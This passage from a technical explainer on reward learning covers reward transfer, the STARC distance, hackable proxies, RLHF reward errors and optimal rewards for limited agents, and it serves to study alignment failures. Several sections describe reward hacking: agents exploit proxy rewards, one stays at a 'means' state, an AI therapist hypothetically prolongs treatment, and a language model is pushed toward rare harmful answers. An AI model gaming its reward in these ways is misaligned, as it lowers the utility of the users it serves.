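The solution is x = 3.1 and y = −18.9. Equations like these always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. Before the repairs, the agent takes the detour, as the user would. After the repairs make the road safer, going directly is worth 2.054 to the agent and 1.004 to the user, while the detour is still worth 1.08 to both. The agent therefore goes directly, even though the detour is better for the user.

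Skalse and colleagues point out that people often learn a reward in a simulation that differs slightly from the real world. If the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the data contain little information about the new states, so the rewards learned for them depend mostly on which kinds of reward the learning algorithm favors.

### How much the theorems rule out

These worst-case results show that some reward fits the data and fails after the change, but not how likely a learning algorithm is to choose it. Few people would guess −101 and 52 when 1 and 1 explain the same behavior. Skalse and Abate suggest that the observer might still get a guarantee that holds with high probability if the true reward is probably simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards, but they leave the details to future work.

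Limiting the size of the rewards would not help with optimal agents. An observer could divide every reward, including the −101 and the 52, by 100 without changing any optimal policy, and the agent would still turn around when the ground became slightly less slippery.

The transition theorem also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If a reward can depend only on the state and the action, successor redistribution is impossible. But potential-based shaping becomes less reliable, because the shaping term can't use the potential of the state the agent actually reaches. It has to use the average potential of the next states, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, and that average depends on the transition rule.

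For example, suppose that the user gets 1 for choosing the direct route wherever it leads, 0 for choosing the detour, and 1.2 for the step out of s1. Shaping with Φ(s1) = 3 on a dry road gives the agent 1 for the direct route, 2.7 for the detour and −1.8 for the step out of s1. Both value the detour at 1.08 and the direct route at 1, so both prefer the detour. If the direct route becomes slippery and leads to s1 one time in ten, its value to the user rises to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.108, and the user now prefers it. Its value to the agent falls to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × (−1.8) = 0.838, so the agent keeps taking the detour. If the agent's reward could depend on the next state, the agent would get 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 whenever it slipped and would value the direct route exactly as the user does.

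Excluding rewards that depend on the next state therefore narrows the possibilities but doesn't make transfer safe. In the grid of 100 squares, shaping leaves only 100 free numbers. If the transition rule changed for all 400 pairs of a square and a move, redistribution could set the expected reward of each pair separately.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

An older proposal restricts rewards further. Fu, Luo and Levine introduced the adversarial method that Kang later examined in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They call a reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition rule in some set. When the learned reward could depend on the action, their method recovered how much better or worse each action was than the expert's average in the training environment. Such a reward encourages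 an agent to copy the expert's actions even where they no longer make sense.

If the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward can be required to depend only on the state too. The average shaping term must then be the same for every action in a state. When moves are deterministic and all states are linked, as in Cao and colleagues' theorem, this makes the potential constant, so the learned reward equals the true reward plus a constant. Like the earlier penalty of 0.1 per step, that constant can change the best policy if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

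Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward that works under every transition rule must depend only on the state. This is true if rewards can depend only on states and actions, but false if they can also depend on the next state, because adding potential-based shaping to a state-only reward preserves its optimal policies under every transition rule.

They tested the restriction to state-only rewards by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new agent in another. In a maze, they moved a wall to block the old path, and only their method with state-only rewards reached the goal consistently. In a second test, they learned a reward on a simulated four-legged "ant", then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An agent trained with the state-only reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on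 the true reward and −59 for one that kept the old policy. An earlier adversarial method scored −43 even with state-only rewards, so the restriction did not help a method that already learned poorly.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a counterexample showing that the condition about links is not enough when transitions are random. The agent gets a reward of 0 in the first of two states and 1 in the second. Whatever it does, it lands in the first state with probability 0.75 and in the second with probability 0.25. The states are linked because both can follow the same state. But the agent's actions have no effect, so it chooses them at random under any state-only reward, including the negative of the true one. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*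 (2024) replaces the condition about links with one on the rank of a matrix built from the transition rule, for γ close to 1. It also assumes that each state has a single optimal action, which excludes this counterexample.

Many users also care about more than the agent's current state. The user in the three-state environment values the two steps out of s0 at 1 and 0, which no state-only reward can express. A designer could add an extra state for each step and attach the rewards to those states. Skalse and colleagues note that this works for describing a task, but that an observer trying to learn the reward may have no data about the extra states.

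### When the new environment is similar

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow rewards to depend on states and actions, and ask how much return an agent loses if the learned reward is only approximately right. They assume that both the expert and the new agent get a bonus for unpredictability, such as entropy. The directions in which shaping moves the reward differ somewhat between two transition rules, and they measure this difference by the angles between the two sets of directions.

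A reward learned from one expert provably still works approximately if the new transition rule is close to the old one. Once the reward fits the expert well enough, the bound on the loss is proportional to the squared sine of the largest angle. For a grid of 100 squares with four moves and γ = 0.9, that sine is at most 45 times the size of the change in the transition rule. Halving the limit on the change therefore reduces the bound on the loss to a quarter.

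Skalse and Abate, by contrast, find the maximum distance however small the change is. The results are compatible because their assumptions and measures differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude rewards that depend on the next state and limit how far apart the candidate rewards can be. Their agents also weigh rewards against an entropy bonus of fixed size, so dividing all rewards by 100 would change the behavior. They measure the return lost, while Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of the rewards. Two tiny rewards can therefore be as far apart as possible even if mistaking one for the other loses almost no return. For a user who knows roughly how large the rewards are and expects only small changes, the bound on lost return is more relevant.

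A reward learned from experts in two environments can work under every transition rule, but with limited data the environments must differ more than slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their two-state example with a second environment, where one action has a slight effect in one state. The two environments together determine the reward up to a constant in theory, but the negative of the true reward still fits both almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can control which state it goes to, using that negative reward lowers the return by about 4.8.

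They also tested this in a windy grid, with one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments differ more, and the learned reward then worked better in a south wind or with the controls rearranged. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With entropy as the bonus, one factor in the bound on the loss is e raised to the power 2R/((1 − γ)λ), where R is the largest reward and λ is the weight of the bonus. With R = λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is about 485 million.

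### Choosing where to watch the expert

Changing an environment may take less effort than getting an expert to demonstrate a task in it. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. The learner first tries all the available environments in turn, then picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

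In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave a learner 100 demonstrations in ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions, then measured its largest loss over 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of training set, one in which all the environments differed from each other by similar amounts and one in which some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Largest loss, evenly different | Largest loss, unevenly different |
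|---|---|---|
| Infer the reward, choosing environments from the start | 0.0286 | 0.1263 |
| Infer the reward, using each environment in turn | 0.0315 | 0.1959 |
| Infer the reward from one environment | 0.1818 | 0.2436 |
| Copy the expert's behavior from one environment | 0.1505 | 0.2001 |

Inferring the reward worked better than copying the expert's behavior only when the learner saw the expert in several environments. With data from a single environment, it worked worse. Choosing environments from the start also worked better than trying them all first, although the theoretical guarantee covers only the second approach.

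In another experiment with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner often chose mazes that had no solution. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that all the squares within reach are equally good.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has at most two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect the expert's behavior in any of the available ones, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. For example, if walls cut off one of the goals in every training maze, the learner can't find out what that goal is worth until someone opens a path to it.

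## How small differences in reward become large differences in behavior

A hand-designed reward, or one learned from limited data, rarely matches the user's utility exactly, even if we ignore harmless differences such as shaping. It is usually a proxy, meaning that it agrees with the user's utility only in part. People who use proxies hope that a nearly correct reward will produce nearly correct behavior, but whether it does depends on how they measure closeness.

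### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The straight-line distance between two rewards, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each step, can be a misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why. In the example with three actions, the user values A, B and C at 3, 2 and 1. An agent with rewards of 300, 200 and 100 ranks every policy as the user does, but its reward is about 370 away from the user's utility. Dividing the user's values by 1,000 gives a reward that is only 0.0075 away from its own negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

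A useful distance between reward functions must be unaffected by scaling, shaping and successor redistribution, the three changes that preserve the policy ordering in a known environment. STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that remove the effects of these changes before comparing rewards.

1. Choose any fixed policy π, such as picking actions at random. Replace the rewards for each action with a single number, c(s, a) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s). This is how much better the action is than simply following π.
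2. Divide all these numbers by their overall size, the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Take the ordinary distance between the two resulting lists and halve it, which gives a value from 0 to 1.

The average over next states in step 1 removes redistribution. Shaping cancels because it lowers V^π(s) by exactly Φ(s). Step 2 removes scaling.

In the slippery road example, doubling, shaping and redistribution turned the user's utility into a reward that looked nothing like it. If π's action at s0 is chosen by a coin toss, the steps undo these changes.

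| Action | User's utility after step 1 | Agent's reward after step 1 | Both after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going directly | −0.036 | −0.072 | −0.71 |
| Taking the detour | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.71 |
| Going from s1 to s2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike.

With only one state, step 1 just subtracts the average reward, so the user's 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1. The next table compares this user with six agents. The last column gives the most the user can lose when the agent switches to a policy it ranks at least as high as its old one. This loss is a share of the gap between the user's best and worst policies.

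| Agent's rewards for A, B, C | STARC distance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 3, 2.5, 1 | 0.14 | 25% |
| 0, −1, −1 | 0.26 | 50% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 3, 0, 3 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 100% |

A distance of 1 again means exactly opposite rankings. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5 as the typical value for unrelated rewards, but the halved distance used here is √2/2, or about 0.71, for two perpendicular lists, as in the fifth row.

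In the table, the largest loss is always between one and two times the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that limits of this kind exist in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Write J_U for the user's expected utility, J_A for the agent's expected return and d for the distance. If J_A(π₂) ≥ J_A(π₁), then

J_U(π₁) − J_U(π₂) ≤ K · (max J_U − min J_U) · d.

The loss also has a lower bound. For any two rewards, some pair of policies satisfies the same condition, and switching from one to the other lowers the user's utility by at least k · (max J_U − min J_U) · d. The positive constants K and k depend on the environment but not on the rewards. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some change the agent would accept greatly lowers the user's utility. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant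 factors.

The lower bound concerns the worst change of policy, which the agent may never make. If an agent with rewards 3, 1 and 2 has already settled on A, the user loses no utility, although the agent's distance is 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 measures predict the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. EPIC, an older measure that ignores shaping and scaling but not redistribution, had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, compared with 0.86 for the corresponding STARC distance.

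In large environments, a program has to use samples to estimate the distance, and the estimate can be far off. When Skalse and colleagues compared the original reward with a shaped copy of it on a simulated robot arm, the true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9 on the unhalved scale, which runs to 2. The estimates did rank four altered rewards correctly, from the shaped copy to the exact negative. A developer could use such estimates to help choose between proxies, but not to certify that one is safe.

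### Proxies that can never harm the user

A stricter standard would rule out even small losses. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy raises its expected return while lowering the user's expected utility. They proved the result cited earlier. If the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the user does, or if the proxy or the user's utility gives every policy the same expected return. The paper's abstract leaves out proxies that share the user's ranking, but the theorem must include them because doubling the user's utility produces an unhackable proxy.

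The reason is geometric. A policy in the three-action example is a point in a triangle with corners A, B and C. The user's expected utility and the agent's expected return each rise steadily in some direction across this triangle. If the two directions differ, then from any point inside the triangle, the agent can take a small step that raises its expected return and lowers the user's expected utility.

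For the agent with rewards 3, 2.5 and 1 for A, B and C, the arrows for its reward and the user's utility are only 16 degrees apart. But if it takes B ten percentage points more often, A seven points less often and C three points less often, its average reward rises by 0.01 while the user's average utility falls by 0.04.

In larger environments, each point is a list of expected visit counts, one for each state-action pair. Expected return is still a linear function of these counts. The counts for policies that take every action with positive probability fill a solid region, so small steps in every direction are still possible.

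Even among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, raising the agent's reward can lower the user's utility. Suppose the agent with rewards 3, 1 and 2 for A, B and C takes A 98 percent of the time and B otherwise. If it switches to taking A 97 percent of the time and C otherwise, its average reward rises from 2.96 to 2.97, while the user's average falls from 2.98 to 2.94. This makes the proxy "hackable", but the harm is small, because the user stays within 0.1 of their best average as long as the agent stays within 0.05 of its own.

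If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, imperfect proxies can be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean.

| User's utility for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Unhackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No: the robot prefers the attic to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
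| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No: the robot prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, every utility has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent. The proof treats the user's utility as a vector and rotates it gradually toward a reward that ranks some pair of policies the other way. Because there are finitely many policies, their order can change only at certain angles. At the first such angle, two policies tie before they swap places, and a tie does the user no harm under this definition. In the three-action example, rotating the user's values for A, B and C from 3, 2, 1 toward 3, 1, 2 leads to 3, 1.5, 1.5, where B and C tie.

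These proxies lose their guarantee as soon as the agent can randomize. In the first row of the table, a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time earns a reward of 0.5 and gives the user a utility of 1.5. If it ignores the kitchen and cleans the attic 60 percent of the time, its reward rises to 0.6 but the user's utility falls to 0.6. Most learning agents do randomize, at least while they explore.

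Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to a person's broader values, but they say their definition of hackability may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable because the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. Switching from that policy to cleaning dishes would raise the reward but be worse by the person's values. Training would never find that policy, so the robot will never make the switch. The theorem proves that a harmful improvement in reward exists, but not how large it is or how likely training is to find it.

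### Low error on the data, high regret

Developers usually check a learned reward by measuring its average error on test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) examines when a low error guarantees low regret. It averages the error over the distribution of states and actions that supplied the training data, and expresses it as a share of the range of the user's utility. Regret is again a share of the gap between the user's best and worst policies.

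If the data cover every action in every state, a low enough error does guarantee low regret. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition for keeping regret below a limit L:

error < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J_U / range of R) · (share of the data on the rarest state and action) · L

In the three-action example, the right side is 0.71 times L times the rarest action's share of the data. If the data cover the actions equally and the user wants regret below one half (L = 0.5), an error below 0.118 is enough. If only one data point in a thousand concerns C, the error has to be below 0.00035.

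The learned reward can easily miss that target. Suppose it is correct for A and B but assigns 3.1 to C, which is worth 1 to the user. The average error is 0.001 × 2.1/2, or about 0.1 percent. An agent that maximizes this reward takes C at every step, so its regret is as high as possible.

For any fixed error threshold above zero, a learned reward can have an average error below the threshold and still make a bad policy optimal. Suppose a policy with high regret uses only states and actions that make up less than 1 percent of the data. A learned reward could give all of them the highest value that the user's utility assigns to anything, and match the utility everywhere else. Its average error on the data would be below 1 percent of the utility's range, and no policy could earn more of the learned reward than the bad one.

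For some tasks, no choice of data avoids the problem. If there are more than 100 high-regret policies that use entirely different states and actions, at least one must have less than 1 percent of the data. Fluri's example is a chatbot that can give the same harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space, so some style will be rare however the developer distributes the training data.

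Developers of language models often penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. In the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Fluri and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives a harmful answer one time in a million. The learned reward wrongly scores this answer 16 higher than all other answers, which it rates equally. Since e¹⁶ is about 8.9 million, the trained model gives the harmful answer about 90 percent of the time. Yet if the developer tests the learned reward on pairs of answers from the reference model, only about two pairs in a million will include the harmful answer.

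Making the harmful answer ten times rarer in the reference model protects the user very little. The learned reward then has to overrate that answer by only 2.3 more to have the same effect, and the developer becomes ten times less likely to see it in a test. Fluri and colleagues prove that the failure is possible whenever, for every prompt, the reference model gives some bad answer a low enough probability. They also show that training with a penalty will produce a policy with lower regret than the reference policy if the data cover everything, the error is small enough, and the reference policy was not already the best one under the penalized objective.

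Fluri suggests that such errors may explain why jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, are hard to eliminate. The proofs don't establish this, because they show only that a bad learned reward can pass the test, not how often training produces one. Neural networks also often do much better than the worst case.

### Staying at the means forever

A common error is to reward the means to an end as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much damage this can do in an environment with three states.

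| State | User's utility per step | What happens if the agent chooses "move" |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | It reaches the means with probability ε, and otherwise remains |
| Means | −1 | It reaches the end |
| End | M | It returns to the common state |

The agent can also stay in the common state or at the means, but it always leaves the end after one step. The user wants the highest average utility per step over the long run, without discounting.

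Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one step at the means, and one step at the end. It earns the user 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Always moving is the best possible policy.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the agent a reward of 1 at the means. The full cycle then gives the agent an average of (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21 per step. Staying at the means gives it 1 per step, so the agent goes there and never leaves. The user gets −1 per step, the worst possible average.

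Any proxy reward above 0.198 at the means, not just a reward of 1, makes the agent stay. It stays because the wait after the end is long. If the wait averaged fewer than 19 steps, an agent with a reward of 1 at the means would complete the cycle.

Marklund and colleagues define the error more generally as mixing the user's utility with the value of each state, which is what the user can expect to gain from that state onward. Relative to the common state, the means has a value of 18.6 and the end 19.8. A proxy that is 93 percent utility and 7 percent value gives about 0.37 at the means, enough to make the agent stay there. They prove that however small the share of value is, the agent will stay at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

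The proxy that gives 1 at the means differs from the user's utility in only one state, and only by 2 on a scale from −1 to 20. This difference is larger than it looks because the agent can hardly ever be in the state worth 20, so the user's average ranges only from −1 to 0.19 across all policies. The STARC distance, which accounts for this, is about 0.99 with a discount factor close to 1 and random choices as the fixed policy, almost as large as for exactly opposite rewards.

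Shaping can also reward progress toward the end, but it subtracts the same reward if the agent leaves. Without discounting, if the means has a potential of 2 and the other states have 0, the agent gains 2 on arriving at the means, nothing for staying there and −2 on leaving. Staying is then worth −1 per step to both the agent and the user. Even the full values of 0, 18.6 and 19.8 can be used as potentials without changing which behavior is best, whereas using them as rewards gives the agent 18.6 for every step it stays at the means.

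Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for this environment. They expect similar failures wherever the agent can rarely revisit high-utility states but can easily stay in states that merely lead to them. They point to a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

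Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one kind of treatment, patients resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the therapist earns reward for each short success and nothing once the patient is cured, it may earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever.

### How human choices turn value into reward

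When people compare two short clips of trajectories, in practice they consider what is likely to happen next as well as the rewards within the clips. A chess player who only wants to win may prefer a clip that ends with the capture of the opponent's queen. Such comparisons seemed to be the most informative kind of data about a reward, but that result assumed that people compare only the rewards within the clips.

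Marklund and colleagues analyze the case where people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of its last state, but the learning program is designed as if they counted only rewards. Suppose each comparison shows two one-step clips that start in the same state. The reward in that state cancels, so people choose according to the values of the two states where the clips end. The program fits these choices by adjusting the rewards of those states. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, it learns the value function plus a constant and uses that as the reward. In the example with ε = 1/100, this makes the agent stay at the means whenever M is above about 1.01.

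Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that the program should learn rewards and values separately. It scores each clip by its "bootstrapped return",

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

and assumes that people usually choose the clip with the higher score, with Boltzmann errors. It then fits both r and V to their choices and trains the agent on r alone.

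Suppose two clips both end at the means, so V cancels when they are compared. One shows two steps in the common state, the second of which leads to the means. The other shows two steps of staying at the means. The person prefers the first clip by 0 − (−2) = 2, so the program can infer that a step at the means is worth 1 less than a step in the common state. It no longer includes the value of what follows in the reward for the means.

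Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function represents the person's preferences over whole futures, and that the person compares two clips by comparing the futures they imagine after each. They prove that if a pair of functions r and V fits all the person's preferences between clips, r also represents the person's preferences over whole futures. This holds even if the person's expectations about the future are wrong, since mistaken beliefs affect only V.

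An earlier model by Knox and colleagues scores each action in a clip by how far it falls short of the best one. Under this model, a person's false belief can look like a goal. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right, and wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right. The person will approve of moves to the left. A program that uses the true layout, and treats the person as knowing it, will infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself.

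Marklund and Van Roy tested their model with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed that the robot could pass through them and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices when comparing pairs of clips, but the program recovered the same reward from both. Its typical error fell to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, after about 15,000 comparisons, even though no pair of clips ended in the same state. It learned faster when every clip ended in the same state, especially when differences in value were large compared with the rewards.

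The model also works if people count only the rewards in a clip, because the program can then set V to 0 everywhere. It fails if people judge actions as Knox and colleagues assume but have wrong beliefs about the environment. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model describes real people.

### Repairing a proxy

A proxy that leads to terrible behavior may need only a small correction. In the example with the means and the end, if the designer lowers the proxy's reward at the means from 1 to 0, the agent completes the cycle again, even though the user's utility there is −1.

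*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this idea to fix proxies automatically. Its program trains an agent on the proxy, and a person compares the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be far from optimal. The program then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats the process. When the person ranks two trajectories differently from the proxy, the program could raise the rewards in the one the person prefers or lower those in the other. It favors lowering them, because most known failures come from proxies that reward something too highly.

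Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare whole trajectories instead of short clips, partly to avoid relying on a wrong model of how people judge clips. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, their method found good policies with far fewer comparisons than methods that learn a reward from scratch.

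## How the agent's capability affects the agreement

A designer can test a reward only on the agents available at the time. Later agents may plan further ahead, train for longer or find plans that earlier ones missed. Whether this helps the user depends on why the agent's reward differs from the user's utility. If the two are exactly equivalent, a more capable agent gives the user more utility. If the designer chose a different reward to make up for an agent's weaknesses, an agent without those weaknesses may behave worse. If the reward is an imperfect proxy, a more capable agent is more likely to find the cases where the proxy is wrong.

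### Exactly equivalent rewards

Potential-based shaping leaves the differences in expected return between policies unchanged, so any rise in the agent's expected return is an equal rise in the user's expected utility. But a weak agent may not maximize its full return. If it looks only d steps ahead, the term γᵈΦ(s_d) remains, and the agent ranks plans by their utility over d steps plus the discounted potential of the state where each plan stops. This is why an agent that looked only one step ahead refused the detour when Φ(s1) was −10. In a larger environment with potentials between −10 and 0, this term can shift the comparison of two plans by up to 9 if the agent looks one step ahead, 3.5 at ten steps, and 0.05 at fifty.

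Shaping can also slow an agent that learns by policy gradients. Such an agent tries out its current policy and makes an action more likely if high returns tend to follow it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates more variable.

Suppose the agent in the three-state environment tosses a fair coin at s0 to choose between the detour and the direct trip. In a standard version of the method, each attempt gives an estimate of how much the agent would gain by favoring the detour. The estimate is half the attempt's return if the agent took the detour, and minus half the return if it went directly.

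| Potential at s0 | Estimate after a detour | Estimate after a direct trip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | −0.5 | 0.02 |
| −10 | 5.54 | −5.5 | 0.02 |
| 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a potential of −10, the agent needs over a hundred times as many attempts to measure the average as precisely as it could without shaping. With a potential of 1.04, one attempt is enough. All three agents have the same best policy and find it with enough experience.

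### Rewards chosen for a limited agent

If an agent can't maximize its reward well, the user's own utility may not be the best reward to give it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the choice of reward into an optimization problem. They take the agent as given, with all its limits, and consider a set of possible rewards. The optimal reward is the one that leads this agent to produce the highest expected utility:

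R\* = arg max E[utility of the history that the agent produces when its reward is R].

In evolutionary terms, the "utility" is an animal's fitness and the reward is whatever the animal enjoys or dislikes. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, applies this idea to designers and gives an example from economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after hearing that it is harmless. The fear makes sense for people who can't reliably tell snakes apart and might not survive a mistake.

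An agent without limits finds the best policy for any reward, so if its reward is the user's utility, no other reward can produce higher expected utility for the user. A limited agent may produce higher expected utility with a different reward. The optimal reward for a limited agent is at least as good for the user as the user's own utility, as long as the set of possible rewards includes that utility.

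Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rises by 1 on each step when it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent used Q-learning over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and found that this one produced the highest fitness:

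| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes thirst directly. While the agent is hungry, being thirsty lowers its reward by an extra 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included such a penalty, but the size of the penalty mattered. Under other rewards, the agent spent less of its life thirsty but too little time eating.

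A Q-learning agent would eventually learn that water is useful even if only food were rewarded. With the penalty, the agent doesn't have to relearn this in every environment, but it still has to learn where the water is.

### Results at different planning depths

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied how far ahead an agent could look. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. From some positions, the bird had to look eight steps ahead to see that it could reach the worm. If it couldn't look that far, a reward for eating gave it no reason to prefer one direction over another.

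The researchers added a second reward for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current situation. They searched for the best weights on the two rewards at each planning depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird moved at random, so the reward made no difference. At depth 8 and above, rewarding only eating was optimal. Between these depths, the extra reward helped greatly. In some cases, the bird did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for eating.

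In another experiment, the bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when it was in the same square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.009 |
| Best combination of rewards found | 74.5 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 115.3 |

The user only wants the bird to eat worms, but a bird with exactly that goal ate far fewer worms than one that moved at random. The best combination weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989.

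These experiments show how much a well-chosen reward helps at each level of ability, but Sorg and colleagues chose new weights at every depth, so the results don't show what happens when an agent improves and keeps its old reward. The weights of 0.147 for eating a worm and 0.989 for novelty suggest that the old reward could become harmful. The novelty reward is 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Raising c from 10 to 20 adds about 0.05 to the reward for a step, so three such steps add about as much as one worm. A bird that could see every worm and plan perfectly might therefore skip some of them to vary its movements.

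### When the agent outgrows its reward

The three-state environment shows how this can happen when it includes a road back from s1 to s0 that is worth 0 to the user. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes the direct route, because that gives 1 immediately and the detour gives 0. To correct this, the designer adds a bonus of 1.1 for every step from s0 to s1. The agent replans after each step.

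| Steps the agent looks ahead | User's return without the bonus | User's return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 3 or more | 1.08 | 0 |

The bonus helps the weakest agent and makes no difference to the next weakest. An agent that looks three steps ahead sees at s1 that it can go back, collect the bonus again and still reach s2. That plan is worth 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.2 = 1.96, compared with 1.2 for going to s2 immediately. The agent makes the same choice every time it returns to s1, so it never reaches s2.

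Shaping the reward with the user's own best values would have avoided this, because the best action would then also give the highest immediate reward, however far ahead the agent looked. But the designer would have to know those values. Sorg also shows that for some limited agents, another kind of reward works better than even the best shaping reward.

The closest experimental test is Sorg's "Fish-or-Bait" environment, in which he varied how much time the agent had. The user valued a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms were easy to find, but to catch a fish, the agent had to carry a worm past several barriers without eating it. The agent needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With 25,000 steps in total, learning to fish was not worthwhile in the time available, and the best reward strongly encouraged eating worms and strongly discouraged eating fish. With 26,000 steps, the best reward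 did the reverse.

Sorg also ran agents with these two rewards side by side. The agent with the reward for 25,000 steps kept eating worms. By step 26,000, the other agent had learned to fish and had produced more utility. More time would not have led the first agent to switch to fish, because its reward ranked worms above fish, the opposite of what the user wanted.

Some rewards may lose their influence when the agent no longer needs them. In another of the 2010 experiments, the bird couldn't distinguish two squares in a dark room, so it kept making bad plans. Sorg and colleagues penalized it for visiting places where its predictions were often wrong. It learned to avoid the room and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 when rewarded only for eating. The penalty depends on the bird's errors, so it should shrink if the bird learns to predict better, although Sorg and colleagues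 didn't test this.

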